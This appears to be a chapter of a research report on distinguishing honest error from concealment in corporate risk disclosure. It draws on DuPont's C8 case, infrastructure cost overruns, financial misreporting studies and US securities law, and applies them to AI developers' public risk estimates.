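Outsiders can rarely check G, q and F against a real decision. Shapira, a law professor, and Zingales, a finance professor, could do so for the chemical company DuPont because lawsuits had forced it to disclose thousands of internal documents. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The company released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and neighbors and regulators knew almost nothing about it until the early 2000s.

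By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers and found that two had the same kind of defects. It moved female workers out of the unit but did not tell the public authorities.

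In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and the samples contained C8. Senior executives met that May to decide whether to stop using the chemical, install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled production.

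Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 values:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using C8 until 2013 | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors, at a minimum | $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
| Cost of the incinerator | about $19 million |

The penalties totaled roughly $1.1 billion before adjusting for inflation, but most came due in 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt that year, they were worth a tenth of that.

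Here G is the $19 million saved by not building the incinerator and F is $100 million, so polluting was profitable if the chance of being caught was below 19%. If the only alternative had been to give up C8, even certain punishment would not have deterred a company interested only in profit, since G would then have been $1.1 billion, far more than F. For society, the incinerator was clearly worth building, since it cost a twentieth as much as the harm.

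"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" argues that the executives probably put the chance of exposure below 19%. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered companies a partial amnesty in 1991 for risks they had failed to report, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Some may have been trivial reports filed to be safe, but the number suggests that failing to report was normal. DuPont's exposure also took a lot of luck. A farming family whose cattle had died happened to find a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's managers had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then put settlement money into a health study of some 65,000 people,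 which linked C8 to six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because it gives only the chance that the truth would come out the way it did, and DuPont might have been caught some other way. The 19% also depends on executives having foreseen how late the bill would arrive. If they had expected the same bill within ten years, the break-even chance would have been about 4%. Shapira and Zingales concede that they cannot establish what probability anyone at DuPont had in mind. They seem right that polluting may well have maximized the company's value, but it doesn't follow that the executives made this calculation.

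The evidence on managers' time horizons is firmer. By the time the press took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had served on the board in 1984 had died or retired. News coverage did not connect the other ten with the story or name the business executives who had made the decision. One of the company's chief executives from the 2000s later chaired Bank of America and Shell, which both cited his commitment to sustainability.

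Shapira and Zingales conclude more generally that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. AI developers could cause both kinds, and a hidden flaw that slightly raises the chance of a disaster years later resembles C8 much more than a break-in does. AI companies change faster than chemical companies, and it's hard to imagine one keeping a secret for half a century, but a manager who expects to move on in two years only needs to keep it until then.

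### Choosing not to know

DuPont's executives already had evidence that C8 might be harmful, and they avoided getting more. In 1991 company scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The documents don't clearly show that anyone consciously chose to hurt people. The memo of the 1984 meeting, which left out key facts, records a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and some of those present may have believed it. Shapira and Zingales find in the files that executives were genuinely uncertain how large the danger was and repeatedly decided not to find out.

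A company that deliberately avoids learning about a risk, as in the earlier example of the skipped test, can still report its belief accurately. Deliberate ignorance also leaves less evidence than concealment, because there is no result for a lawsuit to uncover.

Rules against hiding test results can discourage firms from testing. Suppose a firm expects to earn $100 million from an untested product. A test is equally likely to bring good news, which would raise profits to $140 million, or bad news, which would cut them to $80 million if customers heard it. If the law makes the firm publish the result, its average profit after testing is $110 million, so the test is worth $10 million. If the firm may hide bad news, customers will be a little suspicious of silence, and a silent firm might earn $95 million whether or not it has tested. Its average profit after testing is then $117.5 million,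 so the test is worth $22.5 million.

The firm will therefore run a $15 million test only if it can keep quiet about the result. This is the core of Polinsky and Shavell's model. They show that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms know but leads them to learn less. If the test cost $5 million, the firm would run it under both rules, and mandatory disclosure would be clearly better. Mandatory disclosure would also be better if the government could order the right tests, but regulators often don't know enough to do that.

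The type of liability matters too. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result under negligence as with no liability. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule doesn't matter in their model, because customers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk. Shavell argued in a 1992 paper that strict liability also gives companies the right incentive to find out about risks. A company that must pay for the harm whatever it knew gains nothing by staying ignorant, and investigating the risk may show it how to prevent the harm.

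Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that this assumes victims can prove their case. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure must show that the product can cause it, which requires scientific studies that usually only the manufacturer is in a position to run. A manufacturer that runs none is mostly safe from lawsuits. Wagner, a law professor, calls this "immunity for ignorance". Companies that do test face a "penalty for knowledge", because their results may give future plaintiffs evidence and courts don't reliably protect companies for having tested well.

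Chemical testing in the United States fits this account. A 1984 National Research Council study found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. Enough was known to assess only about 10% of them even partially, compared with 92% of drugs and 94% of pesticides, which generally had to be tested before sale.

Fear of lawsuits may not explain all of that gap, since tests also cost money and customers rarely reward companies for running them. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies by Eads and Reuter, who found that product design work was so divided that managers could wrongly assume someone else had checked for hazards. That ignorance isn't deliberate, but it leaves the public as uninformed as deliberate ignorance would.

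Regulation can also penalize companies for learning about the dangers of their products. Under the main US law on toxic chemicals, as Congress passed it in 1976, the EPA could not order tests of a chemical already on the market unless it had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturer. A company could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on sales if it reported a danger, but it had nothing to report if it had never looked for one. Wagner (2004) argues that companies are naturally inclined to stay silent about the harm they cause, and that laws reinforce this inclination when they don't require companies to assess that harm and more heavily regulate those that do.

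But Kierans and colleagues cite research in the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. The same may be true for AI developers, at least for records of careful procedure, but it is probably less true for a record of a specific danger that the company found and did not fix.

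### Willful blindness and its limits

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if the defendant had known it. The philosopher Alexander Sarch explains in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that the law needs a rule like this because, if ignorance were always a defense, people could keep the benefits of a crime and escape punishment by taking care not to find out what they were doing.

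In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The case involved a Hong Kong company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the design was a copy.

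Both requirements would be hard to meet in an AI case. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed test would show its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and cancels the test for that reason. Most people would call this irresponsible, and a 20% chance of such a danger is alarming, but it's hard to call it a high probability. The doctrine suits someone who is nearly sure of the truth and avoids confirming it, but with rare catastrophes, the ignorance that matters most is about things the developer thinks are unlikely.

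The second requirement depends on why the developer skipped the test. Developers also skip tests because of deadlines, a shortage of staff, or doubts about whether the test measures anything, so a plaintiff would need a document or a witness to show that the company feared the result. DuPont left such a document, and it also had a lawyer run workshops to teach employees not to create others.

Even a successful argument establishes only the company's knowledge. A plaintiff who must also prove that the product caused the harm still lacks the result of the test that was never run. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, therefore wants tort law to do more to push companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know. Negligence law already does this in part, because courts can ask whether a reasonable company would have run the test.

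### What the record shows about AI developers

No set of documents comparable to DuPont's has come out of an AI company. The public evidence is mostly press reports from 2024 and 2025, some of which the companies confirmed.

The best-documented case concerns departing staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision for canceling equity. He said the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

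The terms are documented, but what Altman knew about them is still disputed. In the notation above, an agreement like this lowers q, because former employees are among the few people who could expose a hidden hazard. But companies in many industries use such clauses to protect their image, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wrote these to hide a particular danger.

Reports of shortened tests are harder to judge. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that some employees felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted testers who said they now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

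Both sides could be right, since an automated test can do in a day what used to take a team weeks. The shorter schedule is fairly well established, but the claim that the tests suffered is still an allegation. Neither report shows that OpenAI was avoiding a result it feared. Competition would be enough to explain the hurry, and it makes G larger for every developer racing a rival to release.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model, and it published a short report some weeks later. Until then, readers could not tell whether the report was just late, a test had not been run, or a result was bad.

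Evidence that a developer withheld findings is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions from METR's assessment of the research speedup, but readers cannot check it. They do at least know that the redacted evidence exists and that an outside assessor saw it, which they would not know if nobody had mentioned it.

The closest parallel to DuPont's postponed study comes from Meta and concerns social media, not AI models. In a court filing unsealed in November 2025, school districts suing the company alleged that it had dropped a research project after early results suggested that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta replied that it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. A company might stop a study for either reason, but one that wanted the answer could then commission a better study. Whether Meta did so is probably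 better evidence of its motive than the reason it gave.

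## Telling honest error from concealment

A company's conduct after a bad result can reveal more about its beliefs than its explanation does, because a sincere company and a dishonest one would often give the same explanation. An observation helps to tell them apart only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. We can measure how much it helps by dividing its probability if the company is concealing a risk by its probability if the company is sincerely optimistic. A ratio of 5 means the observation multiplies the odds of concealment by five.

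A single understatement of risk has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because honest misjudgment and deliberate concealment are about equally likely to produce it. Researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether a long run of understatements is stronger evidence of concealment. Their debate concerns cost estimates for roads, railways and bridges, which can be checked because the true costs eventually become known.

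### Delusion and deception

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg did much to start this argument. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sets out two models of why forecasts for big projects are too optimistic.

In the delusion model, planners believe their forecasts. They take an "inside view", concentrating on the details of their own project instead of asking how similar projects turned out. This makes them prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when they know that most similar tasks overran. In one experiment, students took an average of 55 days to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted. The inside view also encourages anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Experienced real estate agents valued a house more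 highly when researchers showed them a higher asking price, but insisted that the asking price had made no difference. In a large project, the planned cost becomes the anchor. An AI developer that starts each risk assessment from the rating it gave its previous model could also adjust too little.

In the deception model, planners know that their estimates are too low. A city that wants a tunnel competes with other cities for state money, and it knows more about the tunnel than the state does, so it has a reason and an opportunity to quote a low price. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors give the example of the Sydney Opera House. The premier of New South Wales, Joe Cahill, publicized a low budget and had builders start work before an election so that no successor could stop the project. The building opened ten years late and cost about 15 times its original budget.

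Managers usually explain an overrun as bad luck. Bad luck can explain one overrun, but it should roughly even out over hundreds of projects.

### Error or lie?

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. The final cost was higher in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. On average, rail projects overran by 45%, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

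They inferred from this that planners were lying. They argued that honest forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and that the errors should shrink as forecasters gain experience. They also rejected sincere optimism as an explanation, because it seemed incredible that a whole profession could go on fooling itself for seven decades. They did not call this final proof, which they thought would require asking many forecasters about their intentions. Martin Wachs had earlier asked a small number of American transit planners, who repeatedly told him that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

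Those confessions are better evidence of lying than the overruns are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat optimism that follows incentives as deliberate deception, but people can also sincerely come to believe what their incentives favor, as the students who read the Texas lawsuit did. The larger overruns for rail, where promoters more often have to win votes or compete for grants, are therefore weak evidence of lying. Experience may not correct sincere optimism either, because a planner who underestimates a cost gets the project approved and may have moved on before the overrun becomes clear.

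Their example of the Channel Tunnel is closer to a risk disclosure. When Eurotunnel sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors call the estimate deceptive because it assumed that everything would go according to plan, but the directors may have assumed this too. The prospectus and the final bill establish the whole understatement, p − s, but not how much of it the directors believed. An AI developer makes a similar assumption if it rates a risk as though all its filters were working, without checking that they are on.

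### How selection can look like lying

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a simpler problem with inferring lying from cost overruns. Suppose that planners' estimates are right on average, with as many too high as too low. Governments prefer projects that look cheap, so they tend to approve projects whose costs were underestimated over those whose costs were overestimated. Most of the finished projects will therefore have gone over budget, even though the original estimates were unbiased.

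To find out how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects competing for a place in Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects overran by about 15% on average. With a standard deviation of 50%, the average overrun was about 30%, close to the average in Flyvbjerg's data.

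The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose ten developers have each built a model with a 2% risk of catastrophe. Each makes an honest estimate of the risk, and the estimates are normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The developer with the lowest estimate releases its model and publishes the figure. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the published estimate will average about 1.23%. It will be below the true risk 1,023 times out of 1,024. The next ten models would produce the same result, so the published estimates would stay too low and the errors would never shrink, even though no developer is biased or lying.

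Competition makes the problem worse. The lowest estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low with two developers and about 2.5 too low with a hundred. Eliasson and Fosgerau also prove that a stricter standard for approval increases the average error among the projects that pass, even though those projects are better than the rest. A rule that let developers release only models with a very low estimated risk would probably make releases safer, but would also make the published estimates less accurate.

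In principle, an investigator could distinguish selection from lying by checking the risk estimates of the nine developers that held back. Under selection, those estimates would be slightly too high on average, but if the whole industry were lying or deluded, they would be too low as well. But developers rarely publish risk estimates for models they don't release, and nobody learns the true risk of an unreleased model.

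The illustration is simpler than reality, where several developers release different models. A developer can also allow for selection if it knows that its rivals looked at similar evidence and were more worried. But the illustration shows that one-sided errors alone are poor evidence of dishonesty. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that deliberate deception occurs.

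Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied to two other critics, who had called the sample unrepresentative. They agreed, but said the sample probably understated the problem, because managers with embarrassing overruns are less willing to share their figures. This is a good answer to the complaint about the sample, but it doesn't affect the point about selection, which concerns the proposals that governments turned down. Flyvbjerg's emphasis had also changed, and the 2018 paper described the root cause as "behavioral bias". Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, notes that Flyvbjerg's earlier papers put most of the blame on strategic misrepresentation and the later ones on optimism. If the same kind of data can support either diagnosis, it probably could never have shown which was right.

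Eliasson also tracked Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average before construction was ready to start, mostly because of a minority of projects with enormous increases. But among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged only 4% above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead. Eliasson blames lock-in, because the government almost never canceled a project once it was in the plan, however much the estimate rose. The decision to build therefore rested on the early, unreliable estimate.

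An AI developer could commit itself to releasing a model by announcing it, or building its finances around it, before finishing the safety tests. The risk estimate in its system card might then be accurate but have no effect on the release. For infrastructure, Eliasson thinks it may be impossible to know whether optimism, misrepresentation or selection caused an early underestimate, and that it hardly matters because the remedy is to cancel bad projects whatever the cause. That is sensible for a transport budget, but a court deciding whether someone committed fraud can't ignore the cause.

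### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Data on the overruns don't include what the forecasters believed, so they can't show whether the forecasters made honest errors or concealed what they knew. Two studies of financial misconduct and error come closer to measuring belief.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether the people who packaged and traded mortgages knew that house prices were about to crash. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. Managers who saw the crash coming had good reason to sell their homes, or at least to put off buying a second one.

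The mortgage managers did the opposite. In 2005 they bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also less likely than either group to sell a home without replacing it. From 2000 to 2010, their home trades lowered their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities, who might have known the most, did worse than managers at firms that bought them.

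The gap between the mortgage managers and the lawyers was smaller, and often small enough to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so they can't rule out that some managers bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult to do. The study also concerns the average manager, and a few may have known a great deal. Still, it's hard to see why managers who were hiding what they knew about an imminent crash would have bought so many houses.

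The result covers house prices in general, not the quality of particular loans. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own homes are weak evidence about such loans. In emails that later came out in lawsuits, some people in the same business described the securities they were selling as garbage. A trader could have thought this and still expected house prices to keep rising. That trader would be concealing one risk while sincerely misjudging another. An AI researcher could likewise know that a particular safeguard doesn't work and still honestly believe that the model is unlikely to cause a disaster.

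### How optimism turns into fraud

The second study, Schrand and Zechman's *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), followed 49 companies over time that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of misstating their accounts. In 13 cases, which Schrand and Zechman classify as fraud, the SEC alleged that the main motive was personal gain and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. In the other 36, the executives were usually trying to meet a profit target or satisfy investors, and the misstatements appear to have begun with an optimistic figure.

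An optimistic figure can be dishonest. Some executives may have believed the first misstatement, while others may have knowingly exaggerated a little because they expected next year's profits to cover it. In either case, when those profits did not come, they had to admit the shortfall or knowingly make a second misstatement.

Their misstatements tend to grow because counting sales early leaves a larger gap to fill the next year. Suppose a company earns $90 million every year but wants to report $100 million. In the first year it counts $10 million of the second year's sales early. That leaves $80 million to report in the second year, so it has to take $20 million of the third year's sales, and in the third year it needs $30 million. The real misstatements grew more slowly. In the 36 cases, the median increase was 18% from the first year to the second and 26% from the second to the third,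 although few cases lasted that long. The 13 fraud cases showed no such steady growth, and those companies kept misstating their accounts even when business improved.

Schrand and Zechman checked whether the 36 companies had been unlucky. Underlying profits fell by a median of 38% in the first year of misstatement, compared with 31% at similar companies that the SEC had not accused, so bad luck doesn't seem to be the main difference. Their evidence that the executives were unusually overconfident is mixed. The executives' pay was consistent with overconfidence, but their education and sex were uninformative.

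Schrand and Zechman (2011) classify Enron as a fraud, which counts somewhat against Langevoort's speculation that Enron's people slid from sincere optimism into deception. But the classification depends on the motives that the SEC alleged, which are weak evidence of what anyone at Enron believed at the start. The sample also contains only companies that the SEC pursued, so it would exclude an optimist whose profits recovered in time. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often optimism leads to fraud.

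AI developers face a similar temptation, even though a risk estimate does not have to balance like a set of accounts. Suppose a developer believes in January that a model carries a 0.2% risk and publishes that figure. In March, a new test convinces the people who approve its disclosures that the risk is 2%. By then, customers have built products on the model, and a correction would be expensive and embarrassing. In April, the developer publishes the January figure again. The gap between what it believes and what it states (b − s) has grown from zero to 1.8 percentage points, so repeating the original honest error is now concealment.

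Whether a developer was sincere depends on what it knew at the time, so an investigator has to find out when each test result came in, who saw it, and when the company next made a statement. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure of three security incidents was an honest error if, as the company says, nobody there found the fourth until August, but the same disclosure made in September would have been concealment.

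People rarely change their minds as cleanly as in this example. After the March test, the developer's staff might decide the test was flawed, and some of them might be right. Their estimate can rise from 0.2% to 2% over several months, without any particular day on which the company began to lie.

### Signs of concealment

Outsiders can look for conduct that is more likely from a company concealing a risk than from a sincerely optimistic one. No one seems to have measured how much more likely each sign is when an AI company is concealing a risk, so the figures here are rough guesses, useful mainly for ranking the signs.

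| Sign | How many times likelier under concealment |
|---|---|
| Executives sell some of their stock | 1 to 2 |
| The company protects itself from a danger it plays down in public | 3 to 5 |
| It gives different estimates of the same risk to different audiences at the same time | about 5 |
| The people who approved a disclosure had privately estimated a higher risk | 20 or more |
| It restricts who can see a bad result | about 5 |
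| It reports a bad result that outsiders would have missed | about ¼ |

Private conduct was good evidence of what the mortgage managers believed because buying a house is a large personal bet on house prices. An AI executive's stock is much weaker evidence of what the executive believes about catastrophe. People sell stock to pay taxes or spread their savings, and someone who fears human extinction gains little by moving the money into bonds. The company's precautions are more informative. If a developer tells the public that a model is very unlikely to misbehave but bars it from its own systems, the developer may not believe its statement. It may also just be careful, which is why the ratio isn't higher.

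**Different stories to different audiences** are suspicious only when they concern the same event. Dario Amodei's estimate covers the danger from AI as a whole, while Anthropic's rating covers only its own models, so the difference between them has a ratio of about 1. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report are a better test, since only the private one admitted that AI might already have doubled the pace of the company's research. But Anthropic gave that version to METR, which was going to publish a review. A company trying to hide its uncertainty would be unlikely to do that, so the ratio here is probably nearer to 1 than to 5.

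An internal forecast is the strongest sign because it comes close to recording b itself. Its weight still depends on whose forecast it is, and a worst-case scenario is not a prediction. A high internal forecast is stronger evidence of concealment than a low one is of sincerity, since Wachs's planners had falsified their own numbers to please their superiors. Outsiders seldom see AI companies' internal forecasts unless a lawsuit or an outside assessor reveals them.

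Reactions to bad results are easier to observe. A sincere optimist should be surprised and want to repeat the test and find out what went wrong. A concealer already expected the result and will be more concerned with who hears about it. Explaining the result away is almost no evidence either way, however, because people with a motivated belief do this as readily as liars.

A company's disclosure is some evidence of sincerity if the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic's admission that its bioweapons filters had been off for contractors is fairly good evidence, because outsiders had little chance of noticing. Its disclosure of the fourth security incident is weaker evidence, since METR might have found the record anyway. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o is almost no evidence of sincerity, because users had already seen the problem.

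Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a developer is concealing a risk, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then learns that managers restricted access to a bad test result. If such a restriction is five times as likely when a developer is concealing a risk as when it is not, the odds become 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. If the developer also described the risk as higher to a customer than to the public, another factor of 5 would raise the probability to about 86%. The second step is valid only if the two signs are independent, which they would not be if both came from one manager's fear of leaks to a competitor.

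The starting probability of concealment matters as much as the signs, and nobody has a good figure for AI developers. Schrand and Zechman's 13 out of 49 would be the wrong one to use, because every company in their sample had already attracted the SEC's attention. If the investigator started at 5%, the same two signs would raise the estimate to about 57%.

None of these signs works well for detecting deliberate ignorance, because a developer that avoids running a test has no bad result to hide. The most useful evidence would be a record showing that staff had predicted a bad result shortly before somebody canceled the test.

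## What fraud and securities law make a plaintiff prove

Investors who think a developer understated a risk can sue under several US rules, which differ mainly in how much the investors must prove about what the developer believed. For some forecasts, they must show that the speaker knew the statement was false. At the other extreme, a company that sells stock to the public is liable for false statements of fact in its registration statement, the filing that includes the S-1, even if everyone at the company believed them.

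All these rules protect people who bought or sold securities. A member of the public injured by a model can't use them, however badly the developer misdescribed the danger.

### Rule 10b-5 and the guilty mind

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, forbids false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It covers private companies as well as public ones, and a company can violate it in a press release or a system card if investors could be expected to rely on the document. An investor who sues must prove that the statement was false or misleading about something important, that the speaker had scienter, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

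Companies usually aren't liable to investors for staying silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. They must identify something the company said that the missing fact makes misleading. A developer can therefore hide a hazard without violating Rule 10b-5(b) if it publishes nothing at all about it.

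The requirement that the fact be important also works oddly for catastrophes. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its size, but they measure size by what an investor could lose, which is at most the price of the share. Suppose a catastrophe would make a share worthless. Someone who pays $83, the price Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering in November, and believes the risk is 0.2% when it is really 2% has overpaid by about $1.50. The public could lose vastly more, but the investor's claim doesn't include that loss.

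The Supreme Court has defined scienter as an intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Every federal appeals court that had considered the question by 2007 also accepted recklessness, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Many courts use a definition from a 1977 case, under which speakers are reckless if they depart so far from ordinary care that the danger of misleading investors is known to them or too obvious to miss. The appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading US developers are based, requires "deliberate" recklessness, which is close to intent.

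Recklessness fits deliberate ignorance somewhat better than willful blindness does, because it depends on the risk of misleading investors, which can be obvious even when the developer thinks a bad test result is unlikely. A developer takes that risk if it announces that "thorough testing found no serious danger" after canceling the one test it feared. The case against it is much weaker if it says only that it believes the danger is small.

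Investors also have to make a good case for scienter before they can see the company's files. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to give specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and it normally postpones discovery until the judge has decided whether the complaint does so. The US Supreme Court defined "strong" in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Tellabs made equipment for fiber-optic networks, and investors alleged that its chief executive had assured them demand was healthy when it was collapsing. The Court held that a judge must weigh the innocent explanations against the guilty one, and that the case can continue only if a reasonable person would find the guilty explanation "cogent and at least as compelling" as any plausible innocent one.

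A tie therefore favors the investor. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with this part of the test. He wrote that if someone stole a jade falcon from a room that only two people could enter, nobody would say there was a strong inference that one of them in particular was the thief.

The test resembles the odds calculation for telling error from concealment. The evidence must raise the odds of a guilty mind to about 1 to 1. A judge who starts with a 20% suspicion needs evidence four times as likely under guilt as under innocence, and a judge who starts at 5% needs a ratio of 19. A report that managers restricted access to a bad test result has a ratio of about 5, which would be enough for the first judge but not the second. Judges don't do this arithmetic, and guilt here includes recklessness as well as concealment. Still, a judge's general assumptions about AI developers could decide a case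 before anyone reads the company's internal emails.

Tellabs argued that its chief executive had no financial motive to lie. The Court said that motive matters but an investor can win without showing one. The appeals court then let the case go ahead, partly because the judges found it hard to believe that nobody who approved the statements knew how badly the company's main products were selling.

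Courts usually look for scienter in the people who made or approved a statement, and don't add together what everyone in the company knew. So an investor would usually lose if engineers put a risk at 2% but the executives who published 0.2% believed their own figure. The appeals court in Tellabs allowed an exception for glaring falsehoods. In its example, General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none, and somebody senior must have known that was false. Few statements about AI risk are so obviously wrong.

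The SEC can sue over some honest errors that private investors can't. Under *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), it must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but only negligence under two other provisions that prohibit misleading people in the sale of securities. It can use those provisions against a developer whose misleading statement was sincere but careless.

### Forecasts

The 1995 statute also created a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements", such as revenue projections and plans for future operations. A private plaintiff who sues over a forecast covered by the safe harbor must prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading, so recklessness isn't enough. A company can also protect a forecast by labeling it as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Many courts treat these protections as alternatives, so a forecast with good enough warnings may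 be protected even if the speaker never believed it.

It is unclear whether an estimate of catastrophic risk counts as a forecast in this sense, because the statute's definition mostly covers a company's finances and plans. A claim about the present, such as "our filters are running", does not count as one.

The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. So it does not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's S-1, though it may protect forecasts the company makes now that its shares trade. But under an older doctrine that judges developed, specific warnings can still protect a forecast in a public offering. A company going public therefore has good reason to write long risk factors, whatever it believes about the risks.

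### Opinions after Omnicare

Most published judgments about AI risk are opinions, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its stock sued. A lower court let them proceed because the opinion had turned out to be wrong. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, holding that an honest opinion that proves wrong isn't a false statement of fact, because the speaker claimed only to hold that opinion.

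According to *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, an opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker did not believe it or supported it with an untrue fact. It can also lead to liability if the company left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it.

Suppose a developer's registration statement says "we judge catastrophic risk to be low". The sincere optimist from the earlier table has stated an honest opinion, and a catastrophe would not make it false. The concealer, who believes the risk is 2%, ought to be liable but can reply that 2% is low. To prove disbelief, an investor would need evidence of what the company meant by "low". Anthropic raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" in August, so its terms are at least ranked. A company with such a scale would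 have trouble defending a published "low" if its own staff had settled on "moderate".

Suppose the developer adds a reason, "because our filters screen every conversation". If the filters were off for some users, as Anthropic's were for its contractors, the reason is false. In a registration statement, the developer could be liable even if nobody knew it was false. Giving reasons therefore increases a developer's legal risk. In its February risk report, Anthropic bases its judgment about sabotage on its experience with earlier models, the incentives its training creates and its tests before release. Such reasons help readers judge the conclusion, but they contain factual claims that could be wrong.

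The law comes closest to punishing a bad belief when a speaker omits facts about the basis of an opinion. In a passage quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*, the Court said investors can expect that an opinion is sincere and also that it "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". The words "we judge" suggest that somebody carried out an assessment. If the developer never tested the model, or if its tests clearly contradicted the judgment, the sentence could mislead investors even though the directors believed it. The Court gave the similar example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

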